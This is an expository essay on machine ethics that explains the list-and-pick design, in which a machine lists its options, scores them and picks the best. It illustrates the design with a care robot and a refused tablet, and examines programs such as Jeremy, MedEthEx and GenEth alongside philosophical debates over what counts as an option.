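# Ethical machines that list every possible action and pick one: how the design works and why it falls short

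## What machine ethics is, and the design that lists every action and picks one

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines capable of moral decisions. Most other work on the ethics of AI examines a system from outside, for example by checking whether it treats people fairly or whether anyone can explain its results. Researchers in machine ethics want the system itself to do the moral reasoning. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, treats such reasoning as one more cognitive task to automate, and separates moral decisions from ordinary ones by whose interests count. A hungry person who picks the nearest cheap restaurant weighs only their own wishes. If the same person would rather eat meat but orders tofu because no animal suffered for it, the decision is moral because they also weigh the interests of others.

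The simplest design for an ethical machine, called the list-and-pick design here, has the machine list every action open to it, predict what each would lead to, score the results by a moral standard, and carry out the action that scores highest. In a hypothetical example, a home-care robot brings a patient a tablet and the patient refuses it. The robot must then choose what to do next, and staying where it is counts as an action.

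### Moor's four types of machine

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four types by how much ethics they contain. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the types using his examples. An ethical-impact agent has moral effects but no ethics built in. Robot jockeys, for example, freed children from slavery by replacing them in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its programmers left bad behaviour out. A cash machine hands over the right sum, but nothing in its code represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent holds moral principles in a form it can compute with, much as a chess program represents the board and works out its next move from that. A full ethical agent is like a human being, who can make and justify moral judgements and has consciousness, intentions and free will.

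A list-and-pick machine is explicitly ethical, but it can behave the same way as an implicitly ethical one. A tablet dispenser with a lock that makes a double dose impossible is implicitly ethical. A robot that compares giving a second tablet with withholding it, and withholds it because withholding scores higher, is explicitly ethical. The patient gets one tablet in both cases. Slavkovik points out that telling the two types apart requires access to the program.

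### Three families of moral theory

An explicit agent needs a moral standard, and builders have mostly looked to moral philosophy for one. Moral theories fall into three large families.

Under consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends on its consequences. The best known is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's. The most relevant version here is act consequentialism, the view that the right action is whichever available action has the best consequences.

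Duty-based theories, which philosophers call deontological, judge an action by whether it follows rules such as keeping promises, not lying, and not using a person merely as a means. A lie can be wrong under such a theory even if it does some good.

Virtue theories start from the character of the person who acts. Someone applying one considers what a just, courageous or temperate person would do, but has no formula for working it out.

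The list-and-pick design matches the definition of act consequentialism almost word for word. The definition already refers to a set of available actions and the one with the best consequences, so a programmer can read it as an instruction, though philosophers dispute whether a standard of right action is also a method for deciding. The design needs some adjusting to fit duties. It fits virtues least well, because they don't specify what the machine should maximise or which actions it should rule out.

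### The design as a procedure

Write s for the situation the machine is in. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Form the action set A(s), which holds every option: each action the machine could take now, as the machine represents it.
2. For each action a in A(s), consult the outcome model, P(o|s,a). This is the part of the machine that gives the probability of outcome o if the machine takes action a in situation s.
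3. Consult the value function, V(o), which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the action's expected value.
4. Return the action with the highest expected value.

In symbols:

EV(a) = Σ P(o|s,a) × V(o), summed over all outcomes o

chosen action = the a in A(s) for which EV(a) is largest

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the third step with an action that has a 0.2 probability of an outcome worth −2 and a 0.8 probability of an outcome worth 4. Its expected value is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. The machine calculates the expected value of every other action in the same way and compares the results.

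All the moral and practical difficulty is in specifying the action set, the outcome model and the value function. Once a builder has supplied these, the machine only has to multiply, add and compare numbers.

### From Bentham to Jeremy

The idea is much older than the computer. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who helped found utilitarianism, spoke of "moral arithmetic". *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how to do this arithmetic. For each possible action, one estimates the units of pleasure and displeasure that each affected person will probably receive, then subtracts the total displeasure from the total pleasure. The right action is the one with the greatest net pleasure. If two actions tie for first place, the theory counts both as right.

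In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, published in a 1994 collection, James Gips turned this into a list of parts. He wrote that a robot reasoning along consequentialist lines could have a way to describe the situation in the world, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation that would follow from an action, and a way to evaluate how good a situation is. These correspond directly to s, A(s), P and V. Gips lists action generation as a separate part, alongside prediction and evaluation, but several later programs have no part that generates actions.

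Jeremy, the program that Anderson and colleagues named after Bentham's theory in practice, is one of them. A user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then gives a rough estimate of how pleasant or unpleasant the action will be for that person, on a scale of five steps, and of how likely that effect is, on a scale of three. Jeremy turns the words into numbers:

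| Estimate of pleasure | Number | Estimate of likelihood | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The user repeats this for every affected person and every action under consideration. The formula is then short:

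net pleasure of an action = sum, over the people affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

Jeremy displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie. It leaves the acting to the user.

Jeremy's sum differs slightly from the expected value in the general procedure. There, each o is a complete outcome, only one outcome can happen, and their probabilities add up to 1. Jeremy's entries are separate effects, several of which can happen together, so their likelihoods need not add up to 1. The two methods give the same total if an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its effects, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

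### The robot and the refused tablet

Jeremy's scales are coarse enough to work through by hand. Suppose the care robot has five options: do nothing, remind the patient now, remind the patient in an hour, call the nurse, or message the patient's daughter. Doing nothing gets 0 without any calculation. For the other options, the sum includes three kinds of effect. The patient may feel annoyed or embarrassed, the patient may feel relieved if they end up taking the tablet, and a third person may be burdened, such as the nurse who has to interrupt a round or the daughter who starts to worry at work.

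| Option | Annoyance or embarrassment | Relief if the tablet is taken | Cost to a third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | | | | 0 |
| Remind now | −1 × 0.8 | +2 × 0.5 | | 0.2 |
| Remind in an hour | −1 × 0.2 | +2 × 0.5 | | 0.8 |
| Call the nurse | −2 × 0.5 | +2 × 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Message the daughter | −2 × 0.5 | +2 × 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 | −0.8 |

The robot waits an hour. (The table enters the patient twice, once for annoyance and once for relief, where Jeremy's screen calls for a single estimate per person. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on this.)

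The two reminders differ only in how likely they are to annoy the patient. A second reminder straight after a refusal is very likely to annoy, and one after an hour is not very likely to, so the later reminder scores 0.6 higher. Calling the nurse gives the best chance that the patient takes the tablet, but its total score is below zero because the patient may be badly embarrassed and the nurse almost certainly has other work. Someone who thinks the tablet matters more than these drawbacks can easily see which numbers to change.

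### The search, line by line

Stenseke presents the bare list-and-pick procedure as a short algorithm, "exhaustive search with causal oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a question in a single step. Here it takes an action and returns the moral value of what would follow. Stenseke uses it to set aside the difficulty of prediction. It replaces P and V with a single look-up, v(a), leaving only the search through the list. The input is a set E of n possible actions, numbered from 1 to n, which corresponds to A(s).

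| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h ← 0 | Sets the best score found so far to zero |
| 2 | j ← 0 | Sets the number of the best action so far to zero, a number no action has |
| 3 | for each aᵢ in E | Begins a pass through the list, one action at a time |
| 4 | hᵢ ← v(aᵢ) | Gets the current action's score from the oracle |
| 5 | if hᵢ > h | Tests whether that score beats the best so far |
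| 6 | h ← hᵢ | If it does, records the new best score |
| 7 | j ← i | Records which action achieved it |
| 8, 9 | end if, end for | Closes the test and the pass |
| 10 | return j | Gives back the number of the winning action |

In this example, the algorithm evaluates the robot's four active options in the order of the table, leaving out doing nothing. Reminding now scores 0.2, which is greater than 0, so h becomes 0.2 and j becomes 1. Reminding in an hour scores 0.8, so h becomes 0.8 and j becomes 2. The options involving the nurse and the daughter fail the test on line 5. The algorithm returns 2, so the robot will give the reminder in an hour. The algorithm calls the oracle once per action, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list.

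The test on line 5 passes only if an action's score is higher than the best so far, so when two actions tie for the highest score, the machine picks the one listed earlier. Both are right on Bentham's theory, so this does no harm in principle, but the machine's choice then depends on the order in which somebody typed the options.

The zero on line 1 causes more trouble when no action scores above 0. Suppose the robot can only call the nurse, which scores −0.2, or message the daughter, which scores −0.8. Lines 6 and 7 never run, and the algorithm returns 0, which is not the number of any action. The robot will most likely stand still, but that depends on the rest of the software. In the many programming languages that number list items from 0, the robot might instead carry out the first action on the list, even though the algorithm didn't select it.

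These lines are from the preprint. In the body text of the version published in 2024, Stenseke writes only that the algorithm begins by setting "default values", without giving a number. A programmer can fix the preprint's version by starting h at minus infinity, or at the score of the first action, so that the algorithm always picks an action.

The zero also contains an assumption about inaction. A machine that returns no action when every score is zero or less is treating inaction as an unlisted option that scores exactly 0 and wins ties. This is right if the builder has defined V as the improvement over what would happen if the machine did nothing. If every score is then negative, every available action makes things worse, and the machine should do nothing. On other scales the assumption is false. If V measures pleasure and pain, 0 stands for an outcome with neither, but a patient left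 on the floor after a fall suffers, so inaction should score below 0.

The care-robot table gives +2 for a tablet taken and 0 for a tablet missed. Another builder might give 0 for a tablet taken and −2 for a tablet missed. The two builders agree on what matters, because both rate a taken tablet two points better than a missed one. But if doing nothing means that the patient certainly misses the tablet, the second scoring lowers every total in the table by 2.

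| Option | Counting a taken tablet as +2 | Counting a missed tablet as −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 |
| Remind now | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Remind in an hour | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Call the nurse | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Message the daughter | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The ranking has not changed, and waiting an hour is still best. But all the scores are now below zero, so the algorithm as printed returns no action. If the robot stands still when that happens, it ends up with the third-best of five options. To avoid this, a builder has to include doing nothing in the list of options and score it like the rest.

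The situation would not be rare. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, tested exhaustive search in simulated situations where each action had a random value between −40 and +40. With two actions and values spread evenly over that range, about a quarter of the time both actions would have a value of zero or less.

### Listing actions and striking them out

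A machine that follows duties can use the same list differently. It forms A(s) as before, then removes every action that breaks a constraint, which is a moral rule that excludes an action whatever good it would do. If several actions remain, it may take any of them, or it may score them and take the best. Stenseke and Balkenius note that researchers have commonly assumed that duty-based ethics plays this role, as a "logical gate" that blocks certain actions, and mention Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as the familiar example.

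A rule against offering again what a patient has just refused would remove both reminders from the care robot's list, including the one that scored highest. Doing nothing has the highest score of the remaining options, so the robot would do nothing. A rule against telling relatives about a patient's treatment without consent would instead remove only the message to the daughter, and the robot would still wait an hour and then remind the patient.

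Rules like these concern the action itself, and the robot can apply them without predicting anything. Other rules concern what the action leads to, so the robot needs the outcome model to apply them. A rule against letting people come to harm, for example, has the form of a duty, but the robot can obey it only as well as it can predict harm. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an "Ethical Layer", added to a robot's ordinary controller, that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and checks them against fixed rules. The researchers installed it on a humanoid robot with Asimov's laws as the rules. In four experiments, with a second humanoid robot standing in for the human, the first robot kept the "human" from harm.

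Builders have tried a wide range of rules. Zhong and colleagues list systems based on Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war, the rules of the air and the British Highway Code.

Striking out forbidden actions can leave the robot with none to choose from. Suppose it has two rules besides its ban on repeated offers: it must not tell anyone about a refusal without the patient's consent, and it must not let a missed dose pass without doing something about it. The ban on repeated offers eliminates reminders, the consent rule eliminates telling the nurse or the daughter, and the last rule eliminates doing nothing. Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave no action. A builder can rank the rules or let some of them give way, but must then specify which rules give way and when.

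### Duties that can give way: MedEthEx and GenEth

Anderson and colleagues were satisfied that Jeremy's theory is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but most ethicists think it gives wrong answers because in some hypothetical cases it permits killing one person to save five. So the team turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties at once, among them keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Anderson and colleagues object that a person can then justify almost anything by declaring that whichever duty suits them is the strongest.

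Their program MedEthEx learns the missing priorities from examples. It covers a single kind of case, similar to the care robot's, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and a health worker can either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice (avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy), and each action gets a number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, though it would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm, because his death is likely and preventable, and +2 on autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again scores −1 on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept. MedEthEx trained on four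 of the 18 possible cases and derived a principle that covered the rest.

That is a good result from four examples, but there were only 18 cases, and the right answers were those of ethicists who already agreed. MedEthEx changes the last step of the list-and-pick design. It compares actions in pairs and looks for one that beats all the others, rather than reducing each action to one total. This lets a large difference on one duty count in a way that adding up weighted scores cannot express.

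Its successor, GenEth, starts with even less. As Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, explain, the program has no duties at the outset and a single principle, that all actions are equally good. An ethicist feeds it cases, and whenever two of them contradict each other the program calls for a further feature or a finer scale to tell them apart. They demonstrate it on a system that reminds patients to take medication and can notify an overseer if a patient refuses. The ethicist's verdicts in the four cases they go through are these:

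- The patient will come to harm without the medication: notify.
- The medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable: do not notify.
- The medication would remove debilitating symptoms: notify.
- The benefit is small, but the patient does not respond at all, one way or the other: notify.

After the first three cases, GenEth's principle was that one action is preferable to another if it does better by at least one point on avoiding harm or at least three points on benefit. An action that meets neither condition is still preferable if it falls behind by no more than one point on avoiding harm, three on benefit and one on respect for autonomy. The fourth case had the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict, so the ethicist had to add a new duty, to maximise interaction with the patient. Anderson and Anderson note that a system can use such a principle to rank a whole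 list of actions from best to worst, then take the top one.

### Why builders like the design

Part of the design's appeal is that anyone who wonders why the care robot waited an hour can find the answer in one cell of the table. Slavkovik makes the related point that when any machine starts from a stated moral theory, one can test whether its choices agree with the theory, and even prove properties of the program mathematically. When a machine has learned its morals from examples, it is much less clear what to compare its choices to. Slavkovik's cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn conversation from Twitter users but learned to post offensive messages.

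The design is also impartial, because it gives the nurse's −1 the same weight as the patient's −1. Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version of Jeremy might follow utilitarian theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly, whereas people estimate, would favour nobody, and could consider all possible actions.

These advantages are real but narrower than they seem. An auditor can confirm that −1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 and that the robot chose the action with the highest total, but cannot tell from the program whether 0.2 was a fair estimate of the patient's annoyance. The calculation is impartial only among people who have an entry in the table. Jeremy evaluates only the actions its user types in, not all possible actions.

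Builders have used act utilitarianism despite this. Zhong and colleagues list seven works that draw on it, dating from 2005 to 2024, one of them on a home service robot.

### Where the options come from

The first step of the procedure is to form A(s), but in practice the set usually exists before the machine starts. Stenseke's search takes the list of actions as its input. In the simulations by Stenseke and Balkenius, the environment supplies the situation and the possible actions, and fixes a value for each. Jeremy's user enters each action by hand. MedEthEx works with two actions in every case, and GenEth starts when somebody types in a dilemma and "its two possible actions".

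This is partly deliberate in an advisory program. One reason Anderson and colleagues built advisors first is that a human user can supply information that a machine would have trouble getting for itself. An autonomous robot in a patient's bedroom has no user to supply it.

Slavkovik describes the same design as the common one. She divides decision-making into four steps: identify the problem, establish the objectives and preferences, work out the options, and choose among them. Most computational agents receive the results of the first two steps as data. Often they receive the options too, and only have to evaluate them and find the best. The care robot, for example, evaluated five options because somebody had already divided what it could do that evening into five. People who notice that something is missing at the fourth step can go back to the third and draw up a better list. Slavkovik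 counts getting a machine to do this among the hard problems of AI.

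## Deciding what counts as one option

The person or program that writes the list first has to decide what counts as one entry. This is easy in roulette, where the options are simply the bets that the rules allow, as Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, but a patient's bedroom has no such rules. Philosophers have written at length about how to rank options and rather little about what makes something an option. Hedden complained of this in 2012, and the complaint recurs in a conference abstract, *Options as mentalia* (2026).

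The formula for expected value cannot determine what counts as an option, because it can be applied to any statement. Hedden's example is the statement that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected value even though there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about now. Similarly, "the patient took the tablet at breakfast" would score higher than all five of the care robot's options, and only a rule about what counts as an option keeps it off the list.

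### What the machine can do, and what it believes it can do

In the chapter "Options and the Subjective Ought", Hedden argues against the obvious rule, which is to list whatever the machine is able to do. The chapter is about what people ought to do given what they believe. In this sense, someone who gives a friend pills they have good reason to think are painkillers has done as they ought, even if the pills are really rat poison.

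In his main case, a hiker called Jane reaches a fast creek. She could in fact wade across, and that would be the best thing she could do, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she would make it. If her options are whatever she is able to do, she ought to wade in. Hedden rejects this, since she is in no position to know it and nobody would call her irrational for turning back. He concludes that a theory of options has to meet three conditions:

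1. If something is an option for an agent, the agent is able to do it.
2. The agent also believes that it is able to do it.
3. Any other agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

Listing whatever the agent believes it can do breaks the first condition, because some of those beliefs may be false. Restricting the list to what the agent correctly believes it can do solves that problem but breaks the third condition. Suppose Jane is now confident that she can cross a creek, and she is right. A twin with the same beliefs and desires is equally confident but faces a creek she cannot cross. Crossing is then an option for Jane but not for her twin, although neither can tell from her own state of mind whether she can cross.

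Hedden's solution is to treat options as decisions. The twin cannot cross, but she can decide to. In his view, what people can decide depends only on their beliefs and desires. He thinks no other theory meets all three conditions.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that no theory can meet all these conditions, including Hedden's. For any agent at any moment, there could be a second agent in exactly the same state of mind whom a bus will kill a microsecond later. The second agent has no time to do anything, even to finish making a decision, so by the first condition it has no options. The third condition gives agents in the same state of mind the same options, so the first agent has none either. Since this applies to every agent at every moment, nobody ever has any options. Koon keeps the first condition, because a theory without it would demand the impossible, and gives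 up the third. An agent's options then depend partly on the world around it. Koon also reports that Hedden has since dropped the second condition, having found no way for decision theory to handle an agent who is unsure what its options are.

Koon's argument is hard to fault, but it only rules out a guarantee that agents are never wrong about their options. A builder doesn't need that guarantee if the machine is rarely wrong. Hedden could still say that decisions are the options an agent is least likely to be wrong about. Koon answers that people often know better which simple movements they can make than which decisions they can make.

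For a robot, the nearest thing to either is a command to its motors or its phone. Commands make better entries than achievements because the formula takes the action as done when it assigns probabilities to outcomes. As Hedden notes, the probability that someone tries and fails, given that they succeed, is zero. If Jane's option is "cross the creek", the formula leaves out the chance that the water sweeps her away. "Hand over the tablet" has the same defect if the robot's gripper sometimes drops things. If the entry is "send the hand-over command", a dropped tablet becomes one of the outcomes in P(o|s,a), with its own probability and value.

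An entry should also not assume anything the robot is unsure of. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who finds a blueberry shrub but thinks the fruit might be poisonous tutsan berries. If the option is "eat a blueberry", the calculation ignores the risk of poisoning. Similarly, suppose the robot is 90% sure that drawer 3 holds the right tablet, and that giving the right tablet is worth 2 and a wrong one −30. The option "give the right tablet" scores 2, but "give the tablet in drawer 3" has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−30) = −1.2.

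| Entry on the list | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Give the right tablet | 2 |
| Give the tablet in drawer 3 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−30) = −1.2 |

If drawer 3 does hold the right tablet, both entries describe the same movement of the same arm.

Schwarz also gives an example of an action that an agent could do but does not know how to do. A person has two berries, one of them a blueberry, and cannot tell them apart. Some decision would lead to eating the blueberry, but the person could not decide to eat the blueberry and be sure of doing so. Likewise, the robot may have two phone numbers and know that one of them reaches the nurse on duty, but not which one. Its list should include "dial the first number" and "dial the second number", but not "call the nurse on duty".

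Schwarz doubts that decisions, as people ordinarily describe them, are fine-grained enough to serve as options. A marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, but could not state the angles of his joints. Schwarz therefore suggests that a model of choice should give each decision the agent can make its own label, which need not describe anything. A robot's command codes are already much like these labels, though the idea is strange when applied to a person.

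### One act, many versions

In 1968 the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates his argument with a teacher on a warm day. The best thing the teacher can do is open the window to let in air and shut the door to keep out noise. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But on Castañeda's reading of utilitarianism, an act is obligatory only if it does more good than any alternative. Opening the window and shutting the door would then each have to do more good than the other, which is impossible.

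Lars Bergström answered that two acts are alternatives only if the agent cannot do both. The teacher can do both, so the theory doesn't require comparing them.

The care robot's table of five options breaks Bergström's rule, because the robot could call the nurse now and also remind the patient in an hour. The builder can fix the table by reading each entry as if it ended in "and nothing else" and adding an entry for each combination worth considering, but the list then grows quickly.

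Even when the entries exclude each other, the builder has to choose how finely to divide them. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to tell the nurse about the refusal. It could do so carefully, from another room, and pass on the patient's reasons, which is worth +10. As things stand, it would do so on speakerphone in front of the patient's visitors, which is worth −5. Not telling is worth 0. (This scale is wider than the one in the earlier table.) If the list has only one entry for telling, the builder has to choose one number for it.

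| How the builder scores "tell the nurse" | Score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| By its best version | +10 | Tells |
| By the version that would happen | −5 | Does not tell |
| By an even average of the two versions | +2.5 | Tells |

The average depends on how many versions somebody happens to think of. If the robot could also put the message on the family's shared screen, again for −5, the three versions average 0 and telling ties with not telling. A fourth version at −5 lowers the average to −1.25, so the robot keeps quiet, even though nothing about the patient, the nurse or the robot has changed. A better method is to weight each version by how likely it is. If the robot would tell carefully with probability p, and on speakerphone otherwise, telling scores 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5, which is above zero when p is more than one third.

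The builder could instead list the versions separately, provided the robot controls which one it carries out. If the robot can change the speakerphone setting, "tell carefully" is an option, scores 10 and wins. Otherwise, "tell carefully" fails Hedden's first condition.

The list also causes trouble when an entry describes only part of what an agent does at one moment. In a 1978 example from Holly Goldman, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally, without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less. Given that she will not accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates while staying in her lane and hits the truck. Goldman proposed evaluating complete descriptions of what Jones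 could do at that moment, such as "stay in lane and do not accelerate".

In Koon's extreme version of this idea, an option specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's control will do over the next short interval. These options never overlap, and there is only one way to divide the agent's possible behavior into them. Koon admits that the full list would be too long for anyone to write out.

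### When the version depends on a later choice

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made the case of Professor Procrastinate famous, though Goldman had published an earlier version. An editor invites the professor to review a book. He is able to accept and write the review, and that would be the best thing to do. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is worse than declining. The puzzle is whether he ought to accept.

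*Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, a summary on the philosophy index PhilPapers, gives the general pattern. Doing the thing well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the agent would do it badly. Telling the nurse fits this pattern, with +10 for telling her well, 0 for not telling her and −5 for telling her badly. Procrastinate's case adds a delay, since whether he does the thing well or badly depends on a choice he has not made yet.

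The care robot's earlier scores can produce the same pattern. Suppose that at eight o'clock the robot can either remind the patient or wait until nine. At nine it will run its procedure again, and charging its battery will then rank above reminding the patient, even though the battery would last without charging.

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Wait, then remind at nine | 0.8 |
| Remind now | 0.2 |
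| Wait, then go and charge at nine | 0 |

Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts it can perform, so the robot ought to wait. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each act. If the robot waits, it will end up charging, which scores 0, so on their view it ought to remind the patient now.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can bring about the worst result. In Goldman's version, Professor Procrastinate agrees to comment on a student's paper but doesn't do it, and the student gets no job offer. Possibilists have to say that the professor ought to agree, however bad the consequences. Possibilists reply that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline if no comments will follow. This keeps the theory consistent, but a robot that is going to charge at nine needs the conditional duty, because that is the one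 that fits its situation.

The strongest complaint against actualism is that it turns bad character into an excuse. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, though he could kill nobody. Most actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one. Jackson and Pargetter soften this by making obligations relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline when the options are "accept" and "decline", but he ought to accept and write when the options are complete plans. He cannot do both, but they argue that he can still do everything he ought, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would accept and not write, so he would have no reason to decline. This does not help a robot whose two lists have different best options, because it can only send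 one command.

At eight o'clock the robot cannot change how it will score things at nine, so it should act on the forecast and remind the patient now. Its builder, however, can change the scoring, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 measures the loss the fault causes that evening. Hedden takes a similar view of people. He thinks Procrastinate ought to decide to decline, and that any criticism should be of Procrastinate's weak will.

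In *Maximalism and Rational Control* (2015), Douglas Portmore tries to settle which options are basic, so that the rest can take their moral status from them. Under maximalism, the view Portmore describes, the most specific options are basic. For example, someone may bake only because she may do some particular kind of baking, such as baking a pie. Portmore uses a test of present control to decide which courses of action are open to an agent. A course of action counts only if the agent could now have intentions, and acceptable beliefs and desires, that would lead to carrying it out. Suppose that at two o'clock the only way Doug can make sure of eating a healthy dinner at six, instead of pizza, is to believe that his life depends on it. That belief would be irrational, so at two o'clock Doug has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner.

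Under this test, waiting and then reminding the patient at nine is an option only if the robot can do something at eight that will make it give the reminder. If it can lock in the reminder, this plan wins with 0.8; otherwise the plan comes off the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that Portmore's view still lets agents escape obligations through their own bad dispositions, and sometimes requires terrible acts. The builder also has to specify what releases the lock, because if the nurse drops in at half past eight and gives the tablet herself, a robot bound to its plan will offer a second dose at nine.

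### Whether waiting is one option

"Do nothing" is a single line in the care robot's table, but a builder can easily put too much or too little under it.

Suppose the builder reduces the choice to calling the nurse or not calling, where not calling covers everything else the robot might do. If the robot would message the daughter whenever it didn't call the nurse, not calling scores −0.8. Calling scores −0.2, so the robot calls the nurse, even though the full table had three better options, at 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Philosophers call this the lumping problem. Their example is a man who will kill someone at home unless he gambles there. Gambling comes out better than not gambling, although he could have gone to work instead. GenEth's choice between notifying an overseer and not notifying one has the same form.

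There is also more than one way to do nothing. The robot can stay by the bed, where it would notice if the patient reached for the tablet, or roll back to its charger, where it would not. It can also wait for different lengths of time. On Koon's account, an agent has a new set of options as soon as it becomes able to change any part of what it is doing. A robot that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 choices in an hour, so "remind in an hour" is a plan made of 3,600 short waits and a reminder. A single second's wait has almost no effect of its own, so its score depends on what the robot is assumed to do next. If the builder scores each wait as if a reminder would follow it, and a later reminder always annoys the patient slightly less, waiting another second will always score highest. The robot will then never give the reminder unless the value function penalizes delay.

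Choosing to do nothing can also have different results from happening to do nothing. Hedden imagines a churchgoer who believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but forgives those who oversleep. If the option is "stay at home", its score mixes the two cases and can come out too high. Scoring "decide to stay at home" instead avoids this. A robot's outcome model could go wrong in the same way if it relied on records of evenings when the robot stood still because it was charging or had crashed. Those records would not show that a patient who has just refused a tablet may take a working robot's silence as agreement.

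### What a builder can fix, and what it assumes

A builder has to settle all these questions by stipulation, because the program cannot run without a definite list. Koon rejects merging options just because they are equally good. Someone could save five dogs from being put down by volunteering at the pound, or by working overtime and donating the pay. These are different things to do, even if they are morally equal. A machine that merged equal options would also need to score them before it had the list.

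Other stipulations are workable, but each contains a moral assumption.

| Stipulation | Moral assumption |
|---|---|
| List commands, not achievements | The robot answers for what it attempts, and a failed attempt is a risk it took |
| List only what the robot believes it can do | Ignorance is an excuse, even when the robot could easily have checked |
| Score an act by its best version | The patient may bear the cost when the robot falls short |
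| Score an act by what would happen | A fault in the robot reduces what others can ask of it |
| Choose afresh every second | An earlier plan, or a promise to the patient, does not bind the robot |
| Make "do nothing" a single entry | Staying with a patient and leaving them are morally the same |

The assumption about ignorance is easy to change. A builder can replace Hedden's second condition with one that Koon prefers, under which an action counts as an option only if the agent ought to believe, given its evidence, that it can perform the action. Koon favours it because it leaves room to criticise agents whose ignorance comes from their own negligence. The builder of the care robot could go further and have it test the nurse's number every morning, so that calling her never drops off the list just because the robot had not checked the number.

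## Actions that nobody put on the list

The care robot scored five options and chose to wait an hour before reminding the patient again, which scored 0.8. Asking her why she refuses was not one of the five. On the same scales, asking has a small chance of annoying her slightly. It is also very likely to end with her taking the tablet, perhaps because she has trouble swallowing it and the robot can bring more water. The total is:

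−1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.4

This is 0.6 more than the best option on the list. Someone could dispute the 0.8 likelihood, but asking beats waiting as long as her chance of taking the tablet is above one half.

The robot cannot choose an action that isn't on the list, however well it searches. A missing action is also hard to notice, because it leaves no wrong number for an auditor to find.

### Where a list comes from

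Designers often write the list of actions in advance. Such a list leaves out whatever the designer did not foresee, and sometimes actions that seemed too obvious to write down. For example, when a patient did not respond at all, GenEth could only choose whether to notify the overseer, and could not check whether the patient was asleep.

A builder can instead give the robot a set of basic moves and a program that joins them into sequences. The moves might be going to a room, picking up an object, playing a recorded sentence, calling a stored number and waiting. The program can produce actions that nobody thought of, such as fetching a yoghurt and then giving the reminder. But if every recorded sentence is a reminder, no sequence of any length contains a question. The builder also has to limit the length of the sequences, because allowing longer ones soon makes the list too long to search.

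The third source is a learned proposer, a program trained on records of what people or machines did in similar situations. It suggests a few actions that fit the current situation. If nurses in the records asked patients for their reasons, it may suggest asking. It tends to leave out actions that are rare in the records, and it cannot learn what the records omit. For example, a medication log might show that a patient refused at eight and accepted at nine, but omit the conversation in between.

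### How options come to people's minds

People cannot consider every possible action either, so psychology is a natural place to look for a better method, but until recently it had little to offer. Smaldino and Richerson observe in *The Origins of Options* (2012) that most research on decision making has studied choices between options that the researchers supplied.

Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, distinguish coming up with options from listing everything one could do. Nobody deciding how to spend an evening considers standing on their head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. In their view, an option usually comes to mind with some evaluation already attached. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, replied that this explains what option generation is but not how people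 do it, and called for models that a computer could run.

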